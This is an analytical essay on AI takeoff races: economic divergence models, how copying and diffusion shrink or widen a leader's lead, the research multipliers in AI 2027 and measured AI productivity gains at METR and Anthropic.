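The strongest version of the argument about money and data requires a model of the whole economy. Sytsma's RAND study *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models competition between two economic blocs. A bloc has a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback keeps widening its lead and, barring a large outside shock, the follower cannot restore the balance in time to matter. The concept concerns income and productivity, rather than world domination as in Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

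The model follows three gaps between the leader and the follower. The technology gap, x, measures how good their AI is. The deployment gap, z, measures how widely they use it in their economies. The hardware gap, h, measures how much equipment they have to run it on. All three are logarithms of ratios, so zero means the blocs are level and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. After an initial period in which the leader gets an outside boost, the gaps change at these yearly rates:

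change in x = λx × x + β × (z or h, whichever is smaller)

change in z = ρ × x + λz × z − τ × (z − h, when z is larger)

change in h = μ × y + λh × h

Each λ shows how a gap changes by itself. A negative value means the gap shrinks through imitation and catch-up investment. For example, a λx of −0.14 halves the technology gap in about five years. The other terms link the gaps. The leader learns how to improve AI by using it widely (β), and better AI is easier to put to use (ρ). Higher income, y, pays for more hardware (μ). If a bloc wants to deploy more AI than its hardware can run, the shortage limits deployment (τ).

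The income gap depends on the other gaps and on how quickly investment responds to them. In the simplest case, capital adjusts immediately and hardware is plentiful, so y = x + z. Slower investment delays the growth of the income gap, but it can't turn divergence into convergence when hardware is plentiful.

Sytsma finds three ways in which the blocs can move apart. If λx is positive, the technology gap feeds on itself, as in an intelligence explosion. If λx is negative, the blocs can still diverge through what Sytsma calls the development flywheel, in which deployment improves the technology and better technology leads to more deployment. With plentiful hardware, this happens when

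β × ρ > λx × λz

For example, if both gaps would otherwise shrink at a rate of 0.2 a year, the right-hand side is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.9, their product is 0.81, far above this threshold. If both are 0.1, the product is 0.01 and the leader's advantage fades.

The third route is reinvestment in hardware. When hardware limits deployment and capital adjusts quickly, the leader can use its extra income to buy hardware, learn from the additional deployment and earn still more. Here the blocs diverge if

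β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

provided the gaps would otherwise shrink. In one of Sytsma's examples, called the stable gap, β is 0.2, μ is 0.05, and λx and λh are both −0.15. The left side is then 0.01 and the right side 0.015, so the gap slowly closes. A shortage of hardware slows the leader down at first, but it can end up protecting the leader if only the leader can afford to relieve it.

Since nobody knows the true parameter values, Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The leader's initial boost lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and each simulation covered 20 years. Conditions favoured convergence in 20 to 24% of runs, and this share barely changed with the length of the boost. A longer boost made extreme outcomes more common. With fast investment, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower in 46% of runs after a three-month boost and in 62% after a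 24-month one. In many other runs the two were technically diverging, but the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

In all, 2,024 runs reached the hundredfold gap. Of these, 1,942 had a positive λx, 80 depended on hardware reinvestment and two on the development flywheel. Sytsma's newsletter summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time of about 10 years for the first group and about 14.5 years for the others. Some runs in the first group took only three years. These times are much longer than the takeoff in AI 2027, so reinvestment seems to matter more for a slow transition than for a race that lasts a few months.

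Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest package of measures, which slowed the leader's research and limited its hardware, prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without a positive λx, but in only 12% of the cases with one. Weaker measures taken early often worked better than stronger ones taken late.

The percentages reflect the chosen ranges more than the likely future. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it is positive in five eighths of the runs on average, and all of those runs diverge by construction. The upper limit assumes that automation makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the technology gap, and that a quarter of the speedup remains after the follower copies the leader. That last fraction is one of the main points in dispute.

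The ranges for β and ρ also favour divergence. Both run from 0 to 1, and Sytsma acknowledges that there is no historical evidence to set them. The product of their midpoints is 0.25, while the other side of the flywheel condition is only 0.108 even with the fastest natural decay in the ranges. The flywheel rarely produces a hundredfold gap by itself, mainly because deployment runs into hardware limits, after which reinvestment takes over.

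The model assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and stays under its operators' control. It leaves out alliances and third countries, and keeps the strength of each feedback constant however large the gap becomes. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, some of the gaps that grow without limit in the model would instead be very large but finite.

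Even if this model correctly forecasts divergence, that would not show that the lead in months was growing. The equations track how many times richer or more advanced the leader is, but not how fast either bloc is growing. A hundredfold gap is a lead of almost 18 years if both economies grow by 30% a year, but less than seven months if both double every month. Two identical blocs that start a few months apart can also diverge in Sytsma's sense while the lead stays constant, as long as their growth keeps accelerating. The model includes reasons why a follower might be poorer and slower than the leader was at the same stage, but without a growth path for each bloc, it can't show how much later the follower reaches that stage.

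## The view that copying shortens the lead

The derivation of a constant lead assumes that neither laboratory benefits from the other's work. But a follower can often learn from what the leader has already done, so it may cover the same ground faster than the leader did, even with fewer chips, and shorten its delay.

### The slipstream

AI 2027 has a single front-runner, OpenBrain, and predicts that the gaps between companies will widen as access to the best models compounds. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), disagreed soon after the scenario appeared. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (April 2025), he argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were close together and that "slipstream effects" would probably keep them there, much as a cyclist riding just behind another can hold the same speed with less effort. Researchers talk at parties and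 change jobs, and confidentiality agreements only partly stop them from taking what they know along. Companies also publish results, and spies steal them. Harms added that OpenAI had once been clearly ahead and no longer was.

Harms doubted that a leader would keep quiet about its progress. Companies need to release models to attract staff and investors, and they would still need to when AI does much of the development. Employees and chief executives also love to talk about their successes. Harms expected that in January 2027 rivals would be training comparable agents less than two months behind the front-runner, and that by August there would be no clear front-runner. By then a centralised Chinese effort might be level or ahead, with fewer chips but better algorithms.

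One of the scenario's authors replied that the race did look closer than it had six months earlier. They still thought a near-tie was unlikely to last and that one company would probably be a couple of months ahead again within a few years.

Staff do move between the leading companies. Fortune (2026) reported figures from the data firm Zeki on researchers and advanced engineers who had left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months. Of these, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Two prominent departures from Google became public in a single week in June 2026 (Southern, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*, 2026). Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of Google's Gemini models, was leaving for OpenAI, and John Jumper, known for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, for Anthropic.

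Moves like these don't necessarily help the company that is behind. Anthropic hired 22 people in such roles for every one it lost in 2025, while DeepMind's ratio had fallen to about two to one by the third quarter of 2026. If talented people prefer to join the company that is ahead, they bring its rivals' ideas with them, and Kokotajlo listed this pull on talent among the factors that lengthen a lead. The hiring figures don't measure how many months of research a new employee saves.

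A follower can learn something even if nobody leaks the details. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, a study of how technology spreads between countries, mention that later adopters can see the first adopters' successes and mistakes. Suppose an AI company tries ten training methods and only one works. A rival that learns which one worked can skip the other nine experiments, which saves a lot of time if experiments are the bottleneck in its research.

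### When most discoveries are public

Kokotajlo gave a simple version of the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. Suppose the leader's own researchers find only 10% of its new ideas, and the other 90% are public discoveries that everyone can use. In the analogy of the two accelerating cars, 90% of the leading car's acceleration now comes from a strong wind that blows on both cars equally. The leading car gets slightly further ahead in distance, but its lead in time shrinks sharply.

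Suppose two laboratories each gain ten ideas a month, nine from public research and one from their own. The leader also has 30 secret ideas that the follower lacks, which puts it three months ahead. If all research, public and private, then speeds up tenfold, each laboratory gains 100 ideas a month, and the follower can cover the 30-idea gap in about nine days. Now suppose the leader's researchers also become slightly better than the follower's, and find 12 ideas of their own each month while the follower's find 10. After a year the leader is 54 ideas ahead, but at about 100 ideas a month that is a lead of only about half a month.

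Kokotajlo concluded that if the leader produces only a small fraction of general progress, keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead during the 20th century.

This depends on public research speeding up too. Suppose instead that AI makes only the two laboratories' own research ten times as fast, and that each laboratory gets this speedup only once it reaches the leader's present position. Public research continues at nine ideas a month. The leader now gains 19 ideas a month. The follower reaches the same position three months later and also starts to gain 19. By then the leader is 57 ideas ahead, which is still a three-month lead at 19 ideas a month.

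So public science has to speed up for the leader and its rivals on the same date. That could happen if the leader sells its best models to everyone, including academics and its rivals' engineers. It is much less likely if the leader uses them only internally, because public science would then continue at roughly its old speed during the most important months.

Kokotajlo still expected leaks and spying to speed up less than research would, and thought this probably made a decisive lead more likely than in earlier periods of fast technological change, but was unsure whether it would be enough to overcome the automatic shortening of the lead. The leader's share of research also matters. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing about 30% of all strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably still gain a decisive strategic advantage.

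### Own research plus a share of the gap

In the wind example both laboratories draw on a common pool. Gan models a follower that learns from the leader directly. Each month, the follower makes this much progress:

a + δ × G

Here a is the speed of its own research, G is the capability gap, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes in a month. If the leader advances by ν a month, the gap changes each month by

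ν − a − δ × G

When the gap is wide, the follower has a lot to copy and the gap narrows. When it is small, there is little to copy and the leader pulls away again. In between is a resting gap, at which the two move at the same speed:

resting gap = (ν − a) / δ

For example, suppose the leader advances 10 points a month, while the follower advances 2 points through its own research and closes 10% of the gap by copying. The gap settles at 80 points, because the follower then copies 8 points a month and matches the leader's pace of 10.

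If the leader moves 10 points a month, a gap of 80 points is an eight-month lead. With copying, the lead settles there, whereas without it a follower whose own research is a fifth as fast as the leader's would fall another 0.8 months behind every month, indefinitely. In general, the lead settles at (1 − a/ν) / δ, which is at most 1/δ, however slow the follower's own research is. This limit is the main reason to doubt that a shortage of chips would make a lead grow indefinitely.

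But if both laboratories did research twice as fast, the gap would settle at 160 points instead of 80, and the lead would still be eight months. So in this simple version, the lead shortens only while progress is accelerating, and a faster but steady pace leaves it unchanged.

Copying can't put the follower ahead, because there is nothing left to copy once it catches up. The leader therefore stays ahead if it progresses at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. If the leader is slower than that, the follower overtakes it if the race lasts long enough.

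If the leader halts altogether, ν is zero and the follower catches up after

ln(1 + δ × G / a) / δ

months. Dividing this by the lead in months gives the ratio of catch-up time to lead introduced earlier.

### Gan's calibration

Gan quantifies this with a version of the model in which research accelerates. The takeoff, from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, takes the leader 18 months at full speed. Research with a given amount of computing power is ten times as fast at the end as at the start. Computing power also doubles every six months, but quadrupling it only doubles research speed.

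If the leader halts, a follower six months behind catches up in 12 months when diffusion closes 10.6% of the capability gap each month. At that rate, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. If diffusion is half as fast, catching up takes 14.9 months.

Gan fitted the diffusion figures to the assumed six and 12 months, so none of these figures is a measurement. The two assumptions come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), which argues that the United States could slow its AI companies for a while without losing to China. It puts the American lead at about four to eight months, and estimates that China would need roughly a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms.

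The fit is sensitive to the inputs. In the simple version of the model, with catch-up time still at 12 months, diffusion accounts for 94% of the follower's progress if the lead is four months and 58% if it is eight months.

There is also some reason to think that 81% is too high. That figure implies that the follower's own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's at the same capability and on the same date. On Gan's assumptions about chips, the leader could do that much research with 1.7% of its computing power. Even the 11-to-1 American advantage in Anthropic's policy paper would leave China with about 9% of the American total, which under Gan's rule gives a research speed of about 30% of the leader's. In the closest case Gan reports, the follower's research speed is 27% of the leader's, diffusion supplies 61% of its initial progress, and catching up takes 9.1 months. Either the follower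 uses its chips much less effectively than the leader does, or a year is too long an estimate of the time it needs to catch up.

The model shows that the lead in months reveals little about a rival. All the followers below are six months behind and moving at the same speed when the leader halts.

| Share of progress from diffusion | Own research speed relative to the leader's | Time to catch a halted leader |
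|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 months |
| None | 71% | 6.0 months |

A follower that relies on copying also slows down when the leader does. AI Futures Project uses this to argue for restraint, since Chinese companies would then have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

In one of Gan's cases, the leader stops for 36 months while the follower continues at full speed. The follower overtakes it, but then has nobody left to copy. After the leader restarts, it passes the follower again and finishes the takeoff first, in month 39.6.

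### What happens to the lead during the takeoff

Gan mainly studies a leader that pauses, but the same equations can be run with both sides at full speed. The table shows where the follower stands when the leader finishes its 18-month takeoff. The figures are calculated from Gan's fitted values and do not appear in the paper. The follower starts six months behind in every case, and its own research ability is the same throughout. The gap, which starts at 6%, is a percentage of the distance the leader covers during the takeoff.

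| Share of the gap closed each month | Lead when the leader finishes | Capability gap at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 10.6% | 4.9 months | 64% |
| 5.3% | 7.9 months | 78% |
| None | 19 months | 101% |

With Gan's fitted rate of diffusion, the lead shrinks by about a month, but the capability gap grows to about eleven times its original size because the leader advances so much in its last few months. Without any copying, the follower has not started the takeoff by the time the leader completes it.

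If the leader halts, halving the rate of diffusion adds less than three months to the twelve months the follower needs to catch up. In a race, the same change determines whether the lead shrinks or grows. The rate of copying matters much more in a race because the leader gives the follower more to copy every month, whereas a halted leader soon leaves it little to copy.

If the leader stopped, the follower would also need far longer than the lead to catch up. According to Gan, this catch-up time is at least 9.9 months throughout the full-speed race.

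### A follower that only copies

An extreme case makes it easier to see how the lead can shrink while the gap widens. Suppose the follower does no research of its own. Each month it closes a share d of the gap, while the leader's capability index grows exponentially at a rate g. (This calculation is not from Gan's paper, but it borrows the 10.6% for d.)

After a while, both indexes grow at the rate g. The follower's monthly growth is then g times its own index, and it must also equal d times the gap. This gives

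leader's index / follower's index = 1 + g/d

The lead in months is the time the leader took to grow by that factor:

lead = ln(1 + g/d) / g

| Leader's growth rate per month | Lead | Leader's index divided by follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.0 months | 1.1 |
| 10% | 6.6 months | 1.9 |
| 25% | 4.8 months | 3.4 |
| 50% | 3.5 months | 5.7 |

When growth rises from 10% to 50% a month, the lead falls from 6.6 months to 3.5, but the leader goes from 1.9 times as capable as the follower to 5.7 times. The follower copies 10.6% of the gap each month, and it benefits because 10.6% of a very large gap is a lot of progress by the standards of a few months earlier. The gap still widens because the follower copies a fixed share of it while the leader adds more each month.

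Economists have used the same equation for decades to describe how poor countries catch up with rich ones. In Nelson and Phelps's 1966 model, as Benhabib and Spiegel present it, a country's productivity grows through its own innovation and through diffusion from the leading country. Followers fall behind until diffusion is strong enough for them to grow as fast as the leader, and then the ratio of the leader's productivity to theirs stays fixed. For a country with no innovation of its own, that ratio is the 1 + g/d above.

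Whether faster progress shortens the lead depends on the scale used to measure the gap. Suppose the follower closes a fixed share d = 10.6% of the gap each month on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of capability is an equal step. The lead is then 1/d, or 9.4 months, however fast progress is. Copying still stops the lead from growing without limit. Nobody has measured which scale better describes how AI companies learn from each other.

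### Can a follower keep copying at the same rate?

A follower may find it harder to copy a leader that is far ahead. A training method that needs 100,000 chips is of little use to a company with 10,000, and a method designed by a much better AI may be hard for the follower's people and models to understand. Benhabib and Spiegel compare the Nelson and Phelps model with a logistic one, which accounts for this by multiplying the diffusion term by the follower's level divided by the leader's, so copying weakens as the distance grows.

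That small change can reverse the result. With d at 10.6%, a follower that only copies can never grow by more than 10.6% a month. If the leader grows by 10%, the follower does eventually keep pace, but with the leader about 18 times as capable and almost 29 months ahead. If the leader grows by 50%, the follower never matches its pace, and in the end the lead grows by about 0.8 months every month. (These figures apply the logistic formula to the copying-only case and are not from the study.)

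Benhabib and Spiegel tested both models on the productivity of 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 and found more support for the logistic one. From their estimates they identified 27 countries with too little schooling in 1960 to catch up, and 22 of these did fall further behind the United States over the next 35 years. The comparison with AI laboratories is loose, because the estimated threshold was an average of 1.78 years of schooling and the staff of a leading AI company are far above that. But the result suggests that followers need some ability of their own to use what the leader has found, and that a model in which copying always gets easier with distance may overstate how well they can catch up.

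But AI could also speed up copying. Suppose it makes copying five times faster while raising the leader's growth from 10% to 50% a month, so that the follower closes 53% of the gap each month. The copying-only formula then gives a lead of 1.3 months, down from 6.6, and the leader is still 1.9 times as capable as the follower, the same ratio as before the speedup. This is the best case for a follower and the only one of these calculations in which the relative gap does not widen.

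Whether copying shortens the lead depends on how the follower gets its information. Distilling a model or stealing its weights is a technical job that better AI might speed up a great deal. Changing employers will probably take an engineer about as long as before, though the new employer's AI may need only days to test what the engineer remembers.

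## How large the research multipliers are and how much each one matters

Every takeoff calculation so far has used Kokotajlo and Lifland's guesses of 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 for the multipliers. If 25 is double the true value, the takeoff takes almost four months longer, but the same error in the 2,000 adds only about two weeks.

### Halving each multiplier in turn

The table's first row shows the 10.3-month path from superhuman coder to superintelligence, calculated as before from the forecast's median inputs. Each of the other rows halves one multiplier or all four. Both followers reach superhuman coder three months after the leader. One then matches the leader's speed at every stage, and the other works at half that speed. The forecast does not include these calculations.

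| Multiplier halved | Length of takeoff | Equal follower's multiplier when the leader finishes | Equal follower's gap then, in human-only research | Half-speed follower finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 months | 67 | 106 years | 13.3 months after the leader |
| Superhuman coder (5 to 2.5) | 13.0 months | 67 | 106 years | 16.0 months after |
| Superhuman AI researcher (25 to 12.5) | 14.0 months | 55 | 105 years | 17.0 months after |
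| Superintelligent AI researcher (250 to 125) | 12.4 months | 128 | 94 years | 15.4 months after |
| Superintelligence (2,000 to 1,000) | 10.8 months | 107 | 102 years | 13.8 months after |
| All four | 20.5 months | 155 | 85 years | 23.5 months after |

The early and middle multipliers determine the length of the takeoff because the leader spends most of its time where research is slowest. The first step takes 4.8 of the 10.3 months, although it covers only four of the 118 years of human-only research. Raising the final multiplier tenfold, to 20,000, would save less than a month because the last step is already short. The multiplier of 25 matters most because it is the speed at the end of one step and the start of the next, so a lower value slows both.

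The late multipliers matter more for the capability gap, mostly after the leader has finished. With a steady multiplier of 1,000 instead of 2,000, the leader does 250 years of human-only research rather than 500 in the three months before the equal follower finishes. Halving the early multiplier of 5 doesn't change the gap when the leader finishes, because the leader does the same work as before in the three months leading up to its finish.

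The half-speed follower also falls further behind in a longer takeoff. If all four multipliers are half as large as forecast, the follower finishes almost two years after the leader, rather than 13 months after.

Capping the multiplier changes the length of the takeoff much more. If it never rose above 250, the takeoff would still take only 12.9 months. If it stopped at 25, the takeoff would take five years, and if it stopped at 5, almost 24 years.

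### How Kokotajlo and Lifland chose the numbers

Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would make the coding part of research about 100 times as fast. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next, so the gain would come from using the chips better. For example, giving one team all of a company's chips instead of a fifth of them might make that team only 1.5 times as fast today, because the chips would often sit idle while people wrote code. With nearly instant coding, the team might be five times as fast. They estimated that this flexibility would multiply research speed by 1.5 to 3, and they multiplied that by smaller factors for running smaller experiments, catching bugs before a run and testing more variables at once. The product was 5.8, with a 90% range from 3.4 to 10, and they settled on 5.

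The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which they rejected because it felt too high. They admit that this also counts against the 5. Two other methods gave 26 and 24. The first started with a multiplier of 7 for researchers who work 30 times as fast but have no extra chips. It multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best, then roughly halved the result because copies of one AI share the same blind spots. The second started from guesses by five current or former employees of leading AI companies about how much faster AI would progress with 30 copies of every employee, each working 30 times as fast. Their guesses ranged from 1.5 to 20 times.

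The two methods, whose close agreement surprised Kokotajlo and Lifland, aren't independent, because both use the factor of 2.5. That factor comes from a survey of eight friends who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The estimate of 26 has a 90% range of 8 to 139.

The 250 comes from multiplying 25 by 10, and the 2,000 from multiplying 250 by 8, so an error in the 25 carries over to the two later multipliers. If the 25 should have been 12.5, the later two would also be halved, and the takeoff would take 17.3 months instead of the 14.0 in the table. The takeoff would take about 25 months at the low end of the 8 to 139 range and just under 4 months at the high end, with the later two multipliers scaled in the same way.

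### Why more labour is not enough

An AI researcher that works 30 times as fast as a person has a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of its own working time. Kokotajlo and Lifland used informal polls to estimate how much this matters. The median answer from six AI safety researchers was that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of their computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, who depend more on large experiments, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the computing power. Working 30 times as fast at 22% efficiency gives the multiplier of 7 above.

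A standard formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas function, describes the same trade-off. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from an AI safety organisation, uses this version:

research speed = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Both inputs are measured relative to their starting level, and "labour" means how fast everyone works. If everyone works four times as fast with the same chips, algorithmic research becomes about 2.15 times as fast. Two other guesses imply almost the same formula: the 40% guess, which gives exponents of 0.6 and 0.4, and METR's guess that researchers must become 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of research. But nobody has measured the exponents well. The Redwood post describes any labour exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 as somewhat plausible, and across that range the fourfold labour speedup makes research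 between 1.5 and 2.6 times as fast.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much a chip shortage slows research. A company with equally fast labour but half as many chips as a rival would work at 73% of the rival's speed. The loss would be larger once the AI researchers run on those chips too.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) combines this formula with a strict assumption about tasks, which is that progress on one can't make up for slowness on another. People work only on what AI cannot yet do. Once AI does 90% of the tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as much human labour. With Redwood's exponent of 0.55, that makes research 3.5 times as fast. On the same assumptions a multiplier of 5 requires AI to do about 95% of the tasks, and 25 requires about 99.7%. (The two percentages are calculations and come from neither source.)

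Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that slow tasks don't set a firm limit on the speed of research. Suppose running experiments takes half of a researcher's time and AI can't speed it up. If AI chooses experiments that are ten times as informative, research can still go much more than twice as fast. In their survey, the median respondent thought a company would progress about three times as fast if all its researchers chose experiments as well as its best one did. This seems right, but there is a limit to how much better the choice of experiments can get, and the figures of 250 and 2,000 depend on AI being far better than the best human.

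Epoch AI's *The future of AI* raises the related problem that limits on parallel work could delay a runaway acceleration even after AI takes over research. A million AI researchers can run many experiments at once, but if each experiment depends on the result of the last, most of the researchers have to wait.

Overall progress speeds up by less than the research multiplier, because chips contribute too. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of progress to algorithms, so ten times faster algorithmic progress makes overall progress about five times faster. With the Redwood post's estimate of two thirds, overall progress would be seven times faster.

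### Diminishing returns in the revised model

In December 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues replaced the old forecast with the *AI Futures Model*, which treats computing power for experiments as a separate input to research. They had also found that the AI 2027 model, for the years before the superhuman coder, wrongly assumed that if AI permanently doubled research effort, software would improve twice as fast forever. In the new model, ideas get harder to find, so the benefit of a constant speedup wears off.

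The important number for the takeoff is how long each doubling of the multiplier takes compared with the one before. In the AI 2027 takeoff forecast, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If only the choice of experiments improves, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long under the new model's median settings.

A three-month lead can be enormous or almost negligible, depending on whether successive doublings of the research multiplier get shorter or longer. This example assumes, for illustration, that the first doubling takes three months. If each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, eight doublings take 9.4 months, and the leader then has a multiplier about 35 times that of an equal follower three months behind. If each takes 1.2 times as long, eight doublings take just over four years, and the leader's multiplier is then only 1.2 times the follower's.

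The doublings get shorter in 38% of the model's simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as quickly as in AI 2027. More chips and better coding also speed up progress, so takeoffs in the model are faster than the 1.2 alone would suggest. Overall, the model gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the AI 2027 median. In other runs, progress stalls and AI reaches superintelligence only after developers add more computing power.

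An automated coder is an AI that can replace a project's whole coding staff. With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance of doing so in under three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and production. Kokotajlo also shifted some probability towards faster takeoffs. Both regard the model's results as a starting point, and Kokotajlo trusts it less on takeoff speed than on dates.

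Most of the change from the old forecast to the new one comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI gets better at research taste, the ability to choose experiments well and learn from them. Some evidence on this exists, but only for current models, which are not close to superhuman researchers. In one test, Anthropic took 129 moments from early 2026 when its researchers had gone down a wrong path, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate model judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. However, Anthropic picked those moments because the researcher had made a poor choice. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

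*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) mentions early results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. After seeing these results, Lifland raised the estimate of how quickly research taste improves, but only from 2.1 to 2.3.

### Waiting at a plateau

Everyone in this discussion accepts that there is a limit to how good software can get on a given set of chips. Suppose that limit is the level of the superintelligent AI researcher. On the baseline path, the leader reaches that level in month 8.3, and its software stops improving.

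| Months after the leader stops | Equal follower's gap, in human-only research |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7 years |
| 1 | 14.9 years |
| 2 | 10.4 years |
| 3 | None |

The follower closes more than half of the gap in the third month, because its research is by then as fast as the leader's was just before reaching the limit. A half-speed follower also reaches the limit, 11.3 months after the leader. The leader's advantage is therefore three or 11 months alone with the best possible software, plus whatever it did in that time. After that, who is ahead depends on chips.

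In practice, the leader would probably slow down gradually as it approached a limit, and the follower would begin to catch up in capability well before either reached it.

The height of the limit matters a great deal, and estimates of it differ widely. Epoch AI's GATE model of AI and the economy assumes by default that software can become at most 10,000 times as efficient as today, while a model by Davidson uses a limit of a trillion times. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider 10,000 far too low. They argue that the best human researchers are not close to any visible ceiling, since research skill varies so much even among people at the same company, and that the space of possible minds is much larger than the range of human ones. In AI 2027, the multiplier reaches a million by 2035, but they say the story would be basically the same if it levelled off at 1,000. The first table supports this for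 the length of the takeoff, which grows by only half a month when the final multiplier is 1,000.

### Measured speedups in coding

Researchers can measure how much today's AI helps people, which gives some evidence about the speed at the start of a takeoff, but nobody can measure a multiplier of 250 yet. Most of the available figures are about coding and come from surveys.

The best-designed study gave the most discouraging result. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took about 20% longer when AI was allowed. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes an attempt, begun in August 2025, to repeat the trial with more developers and newer tools. In the raw results, AI sped up returning developers by 18% and new recruits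 by 4%.

METR considered these newer figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers now refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't time people properly when they ran several AI agents at once. METR thought AI was probably helping more by early 2026, but said its data were very weak evidence of how much more.

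Surveys give higher numbers. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI changed the value of their work. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. These gains in value may not be gains in speed, since someone can use AI to produce more without finishing their most important project any earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial, in which people had overestimated the effect of AI on their time by about 40 percentage points. According to ClawdBytes (2026), a summary of the survey, seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain. METR could check the public work of two of them, and both seemed to have substantially overstated their gains.

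Anthropic has published the most figures from inside a leading company. A reader's comment on the LessWrong version of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document on the model's abilities and risks. Sixteen employees estimated productivity gains of 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%, or about 2.5 times. With Mythos Preview, staff estimated about 4 times. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the staff survey it cited provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the survey's small sample and wording.

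The gains are far larger on narrow, well-defined tasks. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. By May 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, but human review of that code became the new bottleneck.

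Another reason to discount figures based on output is that, without AI, engineers would have built less or built something else. Epoch AI estimated how long it would take engineers to produce their AI-assisted code without AI, and warns that the result is therefore only an upper bound on the time saved.

### From faster coding to faster research

Anthropic also tried to measure progress directly. It combined scores from hundreds of benchmarks into one capability index and compared the recent pace of improvement in its best models with the earlier pace. The recent pace was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where the company divided the two periods. If AI had caused all of the speedup, research would have been close to or past Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling of the pace of progress.

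Anthropic concluded that AI hadn't caused it. The researchers behind the main advances said in interviews that AI had given them no significant help, although the company wouldn't publish the details. Some employees had credited Mythos Preview with major discoveries of its own, but its contributions proved smaller on closer inspection. The index is also uncertain, because few benchmarks are hard enough to test the newest model properly.

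Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would require a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times the fourfold gain its staff reported. The Redwood post describes this estimate as very hard to believe. Under the post's own formula, a 5.3-fold gain would be enough, and the post puts the AI Futures Project's figure at around 8-fold.

| How much faster everyone works | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
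|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times (the Redwood post's guess for Anthropic) | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times (Anthropic's staff survey) | 2.15 times | 1.75 times |
| 5.3 times | 2.5 times | 2 times |
| 20 times | 5.2 times | 3.8 times |

The first and last rows apply Redwood's formula to numbers that the post doesn't work out. The 1.55 is a low-confidence guess at how much faster employees would have to work, in everything from meetings to coding, to make up for losing AI altogether. An employee who finishes a typical task four times as fast with AI may contribute much less than four times as much, because AI makes it tempting to do a lot of low-value work.

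Anthropic's own figures give a similar estimate. If a 40-fold increase in productivity doubles the pace of overall progress, then under a simple power law a 4-fold increase multiplies it by about 1.3. At that pace, a three-month lead is worth just under four months of human-only research. On either estimate, very little compounding had happened by spring 2026.

Anthropic has become less sure that it is below the threshold. In July 2026, it wrote that Opus 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and engineers and had not caused a dramatic acceleration. Its August risk report again found that progress had not doubled, but SiliconANGLE quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that Anthropic saw signs that its models' ability to do research on their own was accelerating.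 METR had already criticised the February report for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automates it.

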